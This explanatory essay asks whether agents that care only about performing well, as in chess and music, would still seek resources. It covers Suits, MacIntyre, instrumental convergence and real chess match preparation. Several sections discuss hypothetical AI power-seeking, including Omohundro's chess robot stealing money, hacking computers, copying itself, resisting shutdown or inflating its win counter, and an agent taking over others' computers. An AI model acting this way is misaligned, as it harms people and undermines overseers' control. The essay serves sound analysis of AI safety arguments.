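# Resource-seeking in activities judged on performance, such as chess and music

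## What does it mean to be judged on the performance and not the outcome?

People judge some activities by their results and others by how well someone carries them out. A company judges a sales campaign by the orders it brings in, while an audience judges a piano recital by the playing. The difference matters in the study of artificial intelligence because of an old worry that a capable agent with almost any goal would gather money, power and computing power to help it reach that goal. An agent here is anything, human or machine, that chooses its actions by some standard. Some philosophers and AI researchers hope that an agent that cared only about performing well would mostly lack this motive. Chess and music are good places to test that hope because both have demanding standards of performance and a long record of what people acquire to meet them.

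A standard is outcome-judged if whoever applies it looks only at the resulting state of the world, however it came about. For example, a sales target of 200 orders by the end of March is met whether the orders came from visits to customers or from a fire in a competitor's warehouse. A standard is performance-judged if whoever applies it looks at how well the agent carries out the activity itself. Listeners at a piano recital, for example, attend to tone, timing and phrasing, and the pianist has nothing further to deliver once the music ends.

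One way to tell the two apart is to keep the result the same and change how it is achieved. Suppose the pianist mimes to a recording by a better pianist. The sound in the hall may well improve, but the pianist has given no recital, or at best a fraudulent one. The warehouse fire, by contrast, doesn't stop the sales target from counting as met.

The labels "performance" and "outcome" describe standards, and the same activity can be judged by several standards. A concert hall manager judges a concert by ticket sales, and a sales trainer can rate a pitch highly even if the customer buys nothing. A "performance-judged agent" is therefore an agent whose own standard concerns the performance. Knowing that someone plays the piano for a living doesn't tell us whether they care more about the playing or the fee.

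### Chess as a mixed case

Chess falls between the recital and the sales target. The *Laws of Chess*, the rules of the international chess federation (FIDE), give each player one objective, which is to attack the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. This is checkmate, and it wins the game. The tournament table shows only a win, a draw or a loss, so a clumsy win that came from the opponent's blunder earns the same full point as a brilliant one. Chess resembles a sales target in this respect, except that only legal moves can produce the point. A player who reaches a mating position by secretly adding an extra queen to the board has not won.

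Chess players also judge the play directly, for example by awarding a brilliancy prize to the finest game of an event. For one such prize, at an online youth championship, the federation asked nine streamers and YouTubers to pick a favourite game, and five chose Nihal Sarin's victory over Francesco Sonis, according to FIDE's *Nihal Sarin wins Gazprom Brilliancy Prize*. Sarin also won the under-18 title, but the player with the best game doesn't always win the event. At the 2026 Prague Masters, Nodirbek Abdusattorov won the tournament and David Navara took the award for the best game, according to ChessBase India's *Is Abdusattorov the strongest player who's missing from the Candidates 2026?*. Prize money is usually awarded for results. *Lazavik Ushers In New Titled Tuesday Prizes With Dominant Win* (2026) lists the prizes for a weekly online event on Chess.com, which include $100 for the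 best game, $100 for the most brilliant move, and $250 for the highest-placed player without the grandmaster title.

Chess engines, the computer programs that evaluate positions and propose moves, have added another measure of performance. After a game, a chess site can use an engine to compare each of a player's moves with the engine's choice and condense the differences into an accuracy score. A player can lose with a high score, after forty good moves and one terrible one. The score is still based on forecasts of the outcome, because an engine's evaluation is essentially an estimate of how the game should end, and an accurate move is one that gives away little of the expected result. A jury may reward a daring sacrifice that a perfect defender would have refuted, but the same move will lower the accuracy score.

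### Suits: a goal and a restriction on means

*What Is a Game?*, by the philosopher Bernard Suits (1967), gives what is still the standard explanation of why it matters that a chess player reaches checkmate by legal moves. A sensible agent at work uses the most efficient means available, but people playing a game use less efficient ones. Runners, for example, go all the way around the track when they could cut across the infield. A poker player who hits another on the head and takes his money is richer but has not won at poker, and a golfer who lies about the score may take home the trophy without having won the game.

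Suits gave the idea its best-known form in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as trying to achieve a specific state of affairs using only the means that the rules permit (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport*, 2020). Under this definition, the rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones, and the players accept the rules just because they make the activity possible. Suits called the state of affairs the prelusory goal, since one can describe it before any game exists, such as a ball in a hole or a runner across a line. He called accepting the rules for the sake of playing the lusory attitude. He also gave a shorter definition, "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

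The clause about why the rules are accepted distinguishes players from other people who restrict their means. A politician may refuse to lie even if lying would get him elected, and someone may refuse to kill one man even to save another. Their reasons lie outside the activity, whereas a player accepts the rules because without them there would be nothing to play. Suits gives the example of a man in a labyrinth. If the man only wants to be outside, and doesn't want to damage the walls, he will gladly accept a lift in a friend's helicopter. If he wants to get out by solving the labyrinth, he will refuse the lift, even though it would take him where he is trying to go.

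The hope about performance rests on agents like that second man, who has no use for an efficient shortcut. But he is still trying to get out, just as a chess player is still trying to win. Suits distinguishes three ends in chess: a certain arrangement of pieces, winning (reaching that arrangement by permitted moves), and playing (trying to win). A cheat can pursue the arrangement alone, but a player has to pursue all three. However much a chess player loves the activity, it consists in trying to bring about a result, so someone who stopped caring about the result during the game would no longer be playing.

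*Illusory checkmates* (2022) argues that chess does not fit the definition because it has no prelusory goal. On this view, nobody could know that a checkmate position was achievable before people played chess, so checkmate is a discovery within the activity, and chess is more like mathematics than like darts. The objection has some merit, since even Suits has to describe the goal as a position in which the king is immobilised "in terms of the rules of chess". If it is right, nobody can specify the result apart from the activity, but there would still be a result for the tournament table to record.

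Unlike a chess game, a music recital contains nothing that corresponds to checkmate. Suits came to divide sport along the same line. Hurka (2015) recounts in *On Judged Sports* that in 1988 Suits separated refereed games from judged performances such as diving and figure skating, and compared an Olympic skater to a pianist in a piano competition. Suits held that in a game we evaluate a player's skill in reaching checkmate and not the checkmate itself, whereas in diving there is only the dive to evaluate.

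Hurka replies that a judged sport can be both a performance and a game. Divers aim to dive beautifully, and they make this harder for themselves by requiring somersaults and forbidding jet packs. Hurka also describes the skater Brian Orser, who went into the final programme at the 1988 Olympics in the lead, with two triple axels planned. Orser replaced the second with an easier double because he thought it would be enough to win, and he came second. The judges assessed only the skating, but Orser was still aiming at a result, the marks. Hurka gives opposite cases too, such as Brazilian football teams that attack because they find defensive football ugly, even though this somewhat reduces their chance of winning. Judging an activity on performance therefore does not guarantee that competitors care about the performance rather than the verdict.

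Suits describes George, a golfer so devoted to the game that his wife and six children have fallen into destitution. Suits argues that golf is still a game for George, though some would say it has ceased to be one, and that this game has taken over his life. George may be scrupulous about every stroke, but the rules of golf only restrict how he gets the ball into the hole. They don't limit how much else he gives up to play.

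### MacIntyre: the child and the candy

Suits mostly takes the lusory attitude as given. Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, describes how somebody might come to have it. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from *After Virtue*, MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn but badly wants candy. The teacher offers fifty cents' worth of candy for one game a week and another fifty cents' worth for a win, and plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child agrees and plays to win. But as long as candy is the child's only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat, provided the cheating works.

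MacIntyre hopes the child will in time find other reasons, in the game's particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity, to try to excel in whatever way chess demands. A child who has these reasons and cheats defeats only himself or herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* describes cheating to win as having become a form of losing. The child at first judged a game by its outcome, so a win by cheating was as good as any other, but now judges it at least partly by the performance.

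MacIntyre uses the example to distinguish two kinds of goods. External goods, which are candy for the child and prestige, status and money for adults, are attached to chess by social circumstance. People can always get them in some other way. Once won, they belong to someone, and typically the more one person has, the less remains for others. Internal goods are available only through chess or a very similar game, and only people with experience of the game can recognise them properly. Players compete to achieve these too, but the achievement enriches everyone who takes part, as W. G. Grace's new way of batting enriched cricket. MacIntyre later called external goods "goods of effectiveness" and internal goods "goods of excellence".

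MacIntyre calls an activity that offers internal goods a practice. A practice is a coherent, complex, cooperative and socially established human activity, partly defined by its standards of excellence. People obtain its internal goods by trying to meet those standards, and in doing so they expand both their abilities and their ideas of what is worth achieving. Chess, music, physics and farming are practices, but tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not. Sinnicks (2014) explains in *Practices, Governance, and Politics* that a practice must be complex because very simple operations cannot stretch human capacities far enough to have real internal goods.

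On MacIntyre's account, the goods internal to an activity can include its product as well as the performance. He counts both the excellence of the painter's performance and the excellence of the portrait among the goods internal to portrait painting, so a painter devoted wholly to internal goods would still want to produce a good portrait. Some philosophers of sport, however, come close to equating internal goods with performance and external goods with outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they draw on MacIntyre to class the goods of excellence as internal and those of victory as external. A recital leaves no lasting product, which is one reason it is a clearer example of an activity judged on performance than painting or mathematics.

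MacIntyre also doesn't claim that devotion to a practice makes people good. Great violinists can be vicious and great chess players mean-spirited, although he thinks such people depend on the virtues of others and miss some of the internal goods themselves. His distinction between internal and external goods concerns what people seek in a practice, not what they need for it. Money is an external good when a violinist plays for the fee, but when the violinist spends that fee on lessons and a better bow, the money supports the playing. MacIntyre does not treat this as a corruption. He assigns the task of getting money mainly to institutions such as chess clubs and universities.

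### Instrumental convergence

The standard formulation of the worry about agents and resources comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom first argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He then argues that we can still predict some of what such agents would do. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve almost any final goal in most circumstances, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is staying in existence, because an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it is still around. Another is acquiring resources. Bostrom credits the idea to earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro, whose best-known example is a chess-playing robot.

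*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that certain things would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will pursue those things, and that agents will pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, even with a guarantee of escape, because other things matter too. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish the third claim, which is the strongest. The distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue also applies to chess and music. A musician who would benefit from a better instrument may or may not try to get one, and will very rarely steal it.

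Bostrom argues that resources matter because they raise the chances that a goal will be realised. This suggests why agents judged on performance might not seek resources in the same way. An agent that wants only to act well in what it is now doing seems to have no distant state of the world for the resources to serve, and it can't treat its own conduct merely as a means to something better. In 2025, Matt MacDermott, who works on AI safety, raised the open question of whether instrumental convergence applies at all to virtue-driven agents, which are moved by a wish to act in certain ways rather than by a ranking of the results.

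In *After Orthogonality*, an essay in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer goes further and argues that rational people do not have final goals. They align their actions with practices, much as MacIntyre describes, and reason by the pattern "promote *x* *x*-ingly". For example, a good mathematician advances mathematical excellence by doing excellent mathematics. Seizing the planet's computers might well lead to more theorems, but it is not itself mathematics, and Grietzer thinks it plausible, with reservations, that the natural boundaries of the practice exclude it. If so, an artificial mathematician that reasons this way could be extremely capable and have no inclination to take over anything.

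The counter-argument is that the quality of a performance depends on earlier inputs, such as training time, teachers, a fine instrument, engine analysis, computing power, or the money that buys them. An agent that cares only about playing well therefore has an incentive to acquire more of any input that would still improve its play.

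## Why would an agent that only wants to perform well seek resources?

The computer scientist Omohundro made the general case that AI systems would seek resources in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In a 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that even a chess robot could do harm. Unless its designers were very careful, it would break into other computers to copy itself, steal resources, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

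Omohundro starts from the economist's utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Omohundro thinks capable systems will come to behave this way because systems that don't can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever without ending up better off.

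*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and more of it should bring more wins. Money would also help, because the robot could buy chess books and hire tutors. Computing power and money therefore become subgoals. Since the utility function rewards only wins, the robot has no objection in principle to robbing a bank for money or breaking into other people's computers. The argument doesn't depend on books and tutors in particular, only on the robot being able to get something that improves its results.

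Omohundro adds that the robot will want resources early, because it can then use them for longer. He calls such subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that an agent will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. So he isn't predicting that every chess robot will rob banks. A designer could give the robot other aims that count against robbery, and he recommends doing so.

### From winning games to playing well

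The 2013 robot is judged on outcomes, since its utility function counts only wins. The argument therefore doesn't yet apply to an agent that cares only about how well it plays.

Three years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro changed the robot's goal to "play good chess" and reduced the argument about resources to a single conditional: if having more resources helps you play better chess, you should try to get more. He says he chose this goal because it is simple to understand and seems harmless. He doesn't remark on the difference between playing well and winning. He holds that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal.

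Some of his other one-sentence arguments are weaker for an agent that only wants the chess it plays to be good. He says the robot should avoid being switched off because it would then play no chess, resist a change of goal because it would then play less, and copy itself because the copies could play more. All of these assume that the robot wants there to be a lot of chess. If someone switches the other agent off after a fine game, it has not played badly, and a thousand copies of it would not improve any of its moves. Only his sentences about resources and better algorithms concern how well the robot plays.

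An agent that values only good play judges a game by the quality of its own moves. That quality depends partly on what the agent had before the game, such as training, analysis or a faster computer. The argument also requires that the agent expects to play again and cares now about how well it will play then. If at least one input would improve its later play by more than the agent would lose in getting it, the agent has a reason, by its own standard, to get that input. It will do so unless some other value or rule outweighs that reason.

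This version of the argument doesn't assume that the agent wants to win. Its most doubtful premise is that the agent cares now about its later performances. Without that premise, the agent could agree that a teacher would make it play better next year and still have no motive to look for one. But the premise is natural for anyone devoted to an activity. Suits' man in the labyrinth refuses the helicopter because he wants to solve the labyrinth himself, and he could want that and still spend the week before reading books about mazes.

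### The routes that a performance standard closes

An agent that values good play lacks some of the robot's motives, most clearly the motive to bribe its opponent. A grandmaster who takes money to lose is still a good player, so the 2013 robot can count the game as a win against one. The agent that values good play gains nothing from the bribe, because its own moves are no better and the game as a whole is probably worse. Threatening the opponent fails for the same reason.

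Falsifying the result is pointless too. Omohundro raised a version of this problem in his 2008 talk. A chess robot will have an internal register that holds the number of games it has won. If its designers tell it to make that number as large as possible, it can skip the chess and increase the number directly. Omohundro proposes writing the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world, so that a robot that wants real wins will leave the register alone. An agent that wants to play well has even less use for a false record of wins, because even an accurate one would not satisfy it.

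Grietzer makes a similar point about science in The Gradient. Scientists mostly try to spread what they believe is true by submitting research to scientific institutions, but they could also use propaganda, fraud, threats, bribery and slander. Drawing on work by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright, Grietzer argues that a community of scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably do so. Scientists who want to advance science by doing good science are not tempted by these methods, because using them isn't doing good science.

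All this holds only if the agent cares about the quality of the play itself and not about someone's measure of it. An agent that wants a high accuracy score from a chess site could tamper with the site's software, and one that wants a brilliancy prize could bribe the jury.

### The routes that it leaves open

An agent that only wants to perform well still has reason to play practice games, study openings and future opponents, get better hardware or a better instrument, and raise money to pay for these. Unlike bribery, these improve the performance itself. After two years with a good teacher, a pianist plays better, and the playing is still the pianist's own.

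The boundary depends partly on who is performing. A human player who consults an engine during a game is like the pianist who mimes to somebody else's recording, because the engine supplies the moves. A chess program plays by calculating, so extra computing power during the game improves its own performance. A standard of good play therefore gives it a reason to seek more computing power even after the game has started.

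An agent that values only good play can still have a motive to commit crimes, because the quality of its play doesn't depend on how it got its resources. A chess move found on a stolen computer is just as good, and a lesson paid for with money from a bank robbery teaches just as much. Such an agent has no reason to commit crimes that spoil the game, such as threatening an opponent into losing, but it could find crimes that help it prepare very useful, such as threatening a grandmaster into giving it lessons.

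One could reply that the standard should also cover preparation, so that an agent must acquire its inputs in a way that belongs to the activity. Grietzer takes this view in an essay in The Gradient, with reservations about where the activity stops, such as whether a mathematician is doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. Grietzer considers these questions complex but not nonsensical. The rest of this section assumes the narrower standard, under which only the performance counts.

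### An example with ten seasons

How much such an agent would acquire depends on something that the phrase "cares about performing well" doesn't specify. A small calculation helps explain this.

Suppose the quality of a performance, out of 100, is 100*k*/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of units of input the agent has. A unit might be a year with a good teacher or a block of computing power. With one unit the quality is 50, with two it is 66.7, and with three it is 75. Each unit helps less than the one before, and the quality never reaches 100. The agent starts with one unit and has ten seasons. In each season it can either give one performance or gain one unit. It should gain any extra units before it starts performing, because a unit gained early improves every later performance, as Omohundro's point about early resources implies.

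| Seasons spent acquiring | Units of input when performing | Quality of each performance | Performances | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0 | 10 | 500 |
| 1 | 2 | 66.7 | 9 | 600 |
| 2 | 3 | 75.0 | 8 | 600 |
| 3 | 4 | 80.0 | 7 | 560 |
| 4 | 5 | 83.3 | 6 | 500 |
| 5 | 6 | 85.7 | 5 | 429 |
| 9 | 10 | 90.9 | 1 | 91 |

If the agent wants the largest total quality, it should spend one or two seasons acquiring resources. In the first, it gives up a performance worth 50 but adds 16.7 to each of the other nine, or 150 in total. In the second, it gives up a performance worth 66.7 and adds 8.3 to each of the remaining eight, which leaves the total unchanged. A third would lower the total by 40. The agent ends with 600 instead of 500 and performs in at least eight of its ten seasons.

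The answer is very different if only the best performance counts, as with a brilliancy prize. Skipping performances then does no harm as long as the agent still gives one, so it should acquire for nine seasons and perform once, at 90.9 instead of 50. The same holds if the agent wants the highest average over the performances it gives. (If it counts a season without a performance as a zero, the average is just the total divided by ten, and one or two seasons of acquiring is best again.) This agent performs only because there is a last season. Without one, waiting for another unit would always improve its eventual performance, and it could go on preparing forever.

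Acquiring resources is never worthwhile if the agent judges each performance only by how close it comes to the best anyone could do with the inputs it has at the time. By that standard, an agent with one unit that plays at 50 gets full marks, and so does an agent with ten units that plays at 90.9. An extra unit raises what the agent can do and the level it judges itself against by the same amount. A season spent acquiring is a season without a performance, which lowers the total score and leaves the best and average scores unchanged.

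People sometimes judge a performance relative to the resources behind it. A piano teacher may tell a pupil that the sonata went as well as it could have on that piano. But a concert audience judges the sound it hears, and a chess engine compares a player's moves with its own choices, whatever training the player has had. An agent that judged itself by either of these last two standards would have a reason to improve its resources, such as the piano or its training.

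### Time horizon and aggregation

In the example, an agent judged on performance can acquire as much as, or more than, an agent judged on outcomes. Suppose that the quality figure is also the percentage chance of winning a game. An agent that wants as many wins as possible then expects five wins from ten seasons of play with one unit of input, and six if it first spends a season or two acquiring more. Its best plan is the same as that of the agent that adds up the quality of its games. An agent that cares only about winning its current game is also judged on outcomes, but it has no use for a unit that arrives next season.

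Whether an agent seeks resources depends on the kind of standard, how far ahead the agent looks, and how it combines its performances into an overall judgement. If it wants the highest total quality and has three seasons, it should spend them all performing. With four seasons, acquiring one unit or none gives the same total, and from five seasons on, acquiring raises the total. With 100 seasons, the best plan is to acquire for eight of them, which gives a total of 8,280 instead of 5,000. In general, the ideal number of acquiring seasons is close to √(*T* + 2) − 2, where *T* is the number of seasons. A longer horizon therefore means more seasons of acquiring, but they take up a smaller share of the agent's time, falling from 8% of 100 seasons to 3% of 1,000.

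That reassuring result depends on the formula's assumption that extra input soon adds very little. If each unit of input added another 50 points without limit, the same agent would acquire resources for four or five of its ten seasons, and for about half of any longer career. The size of the incentive in a real activity therefore depends partly on how fast the returns to training or equipment fall off.

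How quickly the agent acquires resources also matters. Suppose it finds a method that brings ten units in one season, perhaps by taking over other people's computers. After that season it can give nine performances at 91.7, for a total of 825, while the best total it could reach by acquiring one unit at a time was 600. So even when returns fall steeply, an agent that cares about the total across its performances has much to gain from getting inputs faster.

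Two agents could both sincerely claim to care only about performing well, yet differ in whether they have a distant goal that resources could serve. The difference depends on how they aggregate their performances over time. The hope described earlier, that such an agent has no distant goal of this kind, holds if the agent cares only about whether it is playing well now. It fails if the agent wants its career to contain as much good playing as possible, because the agent can use resources to increase that total.

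Grietzer proposes a compromise in The Gradient, chiefly for qualities such as kindness and honesty. The agent adds the quality of its present act to the expected total quality of its later acts. Both terms have an upper limit, but the limit on the later acts is lower. The agent will then accept a slightly worse act now for a large improvement later, but it will refuse a large sacrifice now however much it would gain later. In the ten-season example, suppose the term for later performances can add at most 40 points. The agent would not give up a present performance worth 50 for any number of units, but it might well play at 45 this season if the time saved went on lessons. Such an agent would still acquire resources, but only in ways that fit alongside performing.

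### Does the argument assume a single-minded maximiser?

Critics of Omohundro often object that he has described a very odd sort of agent, and one version of the objection concerns what the agent can do. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project in Utrecht, points out that programmers define a chess program's goal within a search space, the set of possibilities the program examines. In chess, these are moves and positions. Robbing a bank isn't a move, so the program cannot consider it, however much computing power it has. The post accepts that things change if the program's options extend beyond the board. It would not be surprising if a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, once taught chess, killed its opponent.

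This is right about ordinary chess engines, since an incentive has no effect on an agent that cannot act on it. It doesn't apply to an agent that can send messages, spend money or run programs on other computers, because such an agent can acquire inputs from the start.

According to Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the usual scenarios treat an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer", whose one overriding goal determines all its subgoals. Living things, by contrast, have evolved many internal checks that react to different kinds of situation, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. These checks often conflict. People eat without restraint when they are very hungry, and remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry. Heylighen considers this inconsistency an advantage, because when one criterion favours an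 extreme solution, other concerns hold it back. He thinks language models have absorbed a similar mixture of values from the human texts they learned from.

Heylighen also doubts that a single-minded maximiser could work. An agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust, software bugs and nesting birds, then every remedy for each, then how the remedies interfere with one another. It would never finish. This is a good argument against an agent that tries to secure itself against everything, but it is much weaker against a chess player who notices that a faster computer would help, since noticing that takes no exhaustive search.

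Defenders of the argument admit that it is about maximisers. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model of Omohundro's drives in which the agent always picks the best of its feasible strategies. They say that avoiding such agents is one of two ways to escape their conclusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also models the agent as maximising expected utility over final outcomes.

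Having one goal and maximising are different, and an agent can do either without the other. Omohundro's traveller who goes round in circles shows at most that an agent's preferences should be consistent. A consistent agent can still care about many things, and weigh chess against friendship, honesty and sleep. In the ten-season example, the first season of acquiring adds 100 points to the total. An agent with other values will go ahead unless it would lose more than 100 points' worth of the other things it cares about. It will stay away from the stolen computers if it values its honesty more than the extra 225 points they would bring. Its other values limit what it will do for better play, and may well limit it severely, but better inputs still have some value to it.

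This is roughly how people behave. Few golfers let their families fall into destitution, as Suits' golfer George did, but many buy new clubs. Thorstad observes that most of us sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. Heylighen's objection is a strong one against the prediction of a chess-obsessed sociopath, but it gives little reason to doubt that a devoted player will look for a better teacher.

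An agent that doesn't try to maximise its performance may still seek resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss Herbert Simon's old suggestion that an agent could "satisfice", or carry out any plan that is good enough. Suppose that a total of 500 is good enough in the ten-season example. The agent can reach it without acquiring any resources or by acquiring them for one, two, three or four seasons, and under this rule it has no reason to prefer the plan that acquires none. If the agent requires 550, it has to acquire some. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also worry that an agent could meet its threshold by building another powerful agent that does maximise. A satisficer would need a separate preference for using few resources before anyone could count on its restraint.

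*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how closely real AI systems resemble single-minded maximisers. The team put the same questions to AI models many times, usually at least 30. They divided the models' errors into bias, which comes from going wrong in the same way each time, as a model with a firm but mistaken goal would, and variance, which comes from going wrong in different ways. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

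These results count against the picture of current models as hidden maximisers that patiently carry out a long plan. The frontier models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025. The study measured the share of error that was inconsistent, not the amount of error, so a model can become more reliable overall while its remaining mistakes become more scattered. Within one family of models, the larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be less consistent only on the hardest. The results bear less on the modest kind of acquiring, because noticing that more computing time would improve the next answer, and asking for it, is usually an easy step.

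## What do chess players acquire in order to play better, and does it win games?

Chess professionals acquire much the same things as Omohundro's imaginary robot, mainly databases of past games, engine analysis and help from other strong players. They also skip tournaments to gain time for study. This is clearest in world championship matches, because the two players know their opponent months ahead and play each other a dozen times or more.

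### How a team prepares for a match

Most preparation concerns the opening, roughly the first 10 to 20 moves. Every game starts from the same position, so a player can work out strong moves at home, memorise them and play them at the board. The main helpers are called seconds. They are strong players, usually grandmasters, who work for the player before and during the match.

The team starts with databases, which show the opponent's preferred openings and the ideas other players have already tried. Rustam Kasimdzhanov, an Uzbek grandmaster who has worked for several title contenders, described the next stage in *Seconds in chess* (Hank, 2021). Months before the match, a group of grandmasters meets in a hotel room to discuss what they could do differently, then uses engines to analyse as many possibilities as they can. Both players already know the common openings, so the team looks for something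 new 15 or 20 moves into the game, hoping to find a position that they know but the opponent doesn't.

A move that an engine rates slightly below the top move may still be the better choice. Suppose everybody has studied the top move, while hardly anyone has played the other, which sets the opponent a problem with only one good answer. The player's team can spend weeks on that problem before the game, but the opponent will have perhaps half an hour at the board.

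The player then has to memorise the results, since notes and engines aren't allowed during a game. Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026) explains that players prepare a huge number of variations knowing that most will never come up. They also have to understand why the moves in their files are good, because sooner or later the opponent will play one that isn't there.

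Good preparation also saves time. In the 2026 title match in Geneva, each player starts with two hours for the first 40 moves. In game 6 the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, surprised the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, with an unusual version of the Sicilian Dragon opening. Sindarov was extremely well prepared for Gukesh's reply, according to Shahade's *The Masterpiece and the Mistake* (2026). IANS's *World Chess Championship* (2026) reports that Gukesh had to think for a long time, ran short of time and made a serious mistake on move 21. He resigned four moves later.

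The seconds keep working during the match. Each game reveals part of what a player has prepared, so both teams spend the nights looking for gaps in the other side's openings and repairing their own. Hank reports that they rarely find a decisive gap. Kasimdzhanov was Fabiano Caruana's head coach when Caruana challenged Magnus Carlsen for the title in 2018. Both players were so well prepared that they drew all twelve classical games, and Carlsen kept the title only by winning the faster games that followed.

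Preparation can also neutralize an opponent's strongest opening. Vladimir Kramnik took the title from Garry Kasparov in 2000 after reviving the Berlin Defence, which had gone out of fashion. According to Defector, he drew all four games in which he used it.

But an opponent can often avoid the preparation. In game 10 in Geneva, Gukesh's eighth move was new at master level. Sindarov replied on move 9 with a rook move that Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026) describes as the kind that avoids an opponent's preparation. Gukesh then thought for more than twenty minutes. He later had his largest advantage of the match but missed the best continuation on move 25, and the game ended in a draw.

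### What a rating advantage is worth

Chess has an unusually clear measure of how much better one player is than another. The Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number based on past results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, *d* is 0 and *E* is 0.5. With a 50-point advantage, *E* is 0.57, and with a 100-point advantage it is 0.64. The stronger player could score 57% over 100 games with only 27 wins, along with 60 draws and 13 losses.

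Fifty rating points are hard to gain near the top. Gukesh started the Geneva match 84 points below his peak, and Defector's *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026) notes that this left him 26th in the world, the lowest rank of any title contestant since the rankings began in 1971. By the rating formula, a player with Gukesh's peak rating would score about 62% against one with his rating that November.

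If a new second (an assistant who helps with preparation) or a faster computer makes a player 50 points stronger, the rating formula gives the resulting increase in expected score. It can't be used to work out how many points the assistant or computer adds, because ratings come from results, and results reflect everything else as well as preparation. The formula also depends only on the difference between the players' ratings, so if both gain 50 points from better preparation, each can expect the same results against the other as before, although the chess will probably be better.

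### Anand against Topalov, 2010

In 2010, Viswanathan Anand of India defended his world title in Sofia against Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria, who was playing at home. The match set a large investment in computers against a remarkable group of human helpers.

Topalov's team reportedly joined four twelve-core computers and eight eight-core computers into a cluster with 112 processor cores. According to ChessBase's *Anand in Playchess* (2010), the cluster ran a version of the engine Rybka 4 that nobody else could use until the match was over. ChessBase mentioned a price of 100,000 euros but called it a rumour. Datta (2010), in *CHESS #630*, also relied on hearsay in putting the cost at over 110,000 euros, including the exclusive rights to Rybka 4. Topalov also hired Jiri Dufek, who had written Rybka's opening book, the engine's collection of ready-made opening moves.

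Anand's team had eight-core machines and later one with sixteen cores. It learnt of the cluster only shortly before the match and "had to do something in a hurry", Anand said in ChessBase's *Anand's helpers in Sofia* (2010). People connected with a rival engine, Hiarcs, got in touch, and one of them lent Anand a very powerful computer for the whole match. His team used it to check the most critical positions for a couple of hours at a time. Anand said that having such a machine a couple of months earlier would have been quite different.

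Anand's other resource was what he called his "human cluster", the same four seconds (assistants) he had in his previous title match: Kasimdzhanov, Peter Heine Nielsen, Radoslaw Wojtaszek and Surya Ganguly. In ChessBase's *Anand in Playchess* (2010), he explained that they gave every problem to everyone so that as many people as possible would check it. Kasimdzhanov took it upon himself to attack the team's own preparation and report the problems he found.

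Several of the best players in the world also helped. Carlsen, who was then number one, spent a couple of days playing fast practice games with Anand, who wanted to try out unfamiliar positions. The young grandmaster Anish Giri did the same. Kasparov, a former world champion, checked Anand's plans against his own notes and answered questions over Skype. Nielsen had drafted about five hundred questions, which the team cut to 21 or 31. Kramnik joined after the third game. He supplied opening ideas and complained about a poor endgame that Anand kept defending, although Kramnik had once played it himself.

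Anand thought that human helpers and computers helped in different ways. Powerful hardware lets a player trust the analysis more and take risks with more confidence. But the computer may find an improvement for the wrong side, or put a player off a favourite opening over an obscure problem. Human helpers could explain why a move was good. Kasparov could also tell him a story about the opponent that might settle a choice between two moves at a critical moment.

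Anand also tried to make Topalov's hardware less useful. His team avoided positions that a computer could analyse to the end, and for much of the match it also avoided the Grünfeld, a sharp defence. Later he switched to openings that he meant to use only once, which gave Topalov's team little time to study them. For the last game he chose a solid line of the Queen's Gambit and won with the black pieces, which gave him the match by 6½ to 5½.

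### The reports about a supercomputer

After the match, reports appeared that Topalov had also used a supercomputer, but they differ on which one. ChessBase described a Blue Gene/L with 8,792 processors and a speed of around 500 teraFLOPS, or 500 trillion calculations per second. In Chess Daily News' *Interview with Topalov*, he said it was a Blue Gene/P with 8,192 processors. Chessdom's *Topalov training with super computer Blue Gene P* also names a Blue Gene/P, but gives both processor counts and a speed of one petaFLOPS, twice ChessBase's figure.

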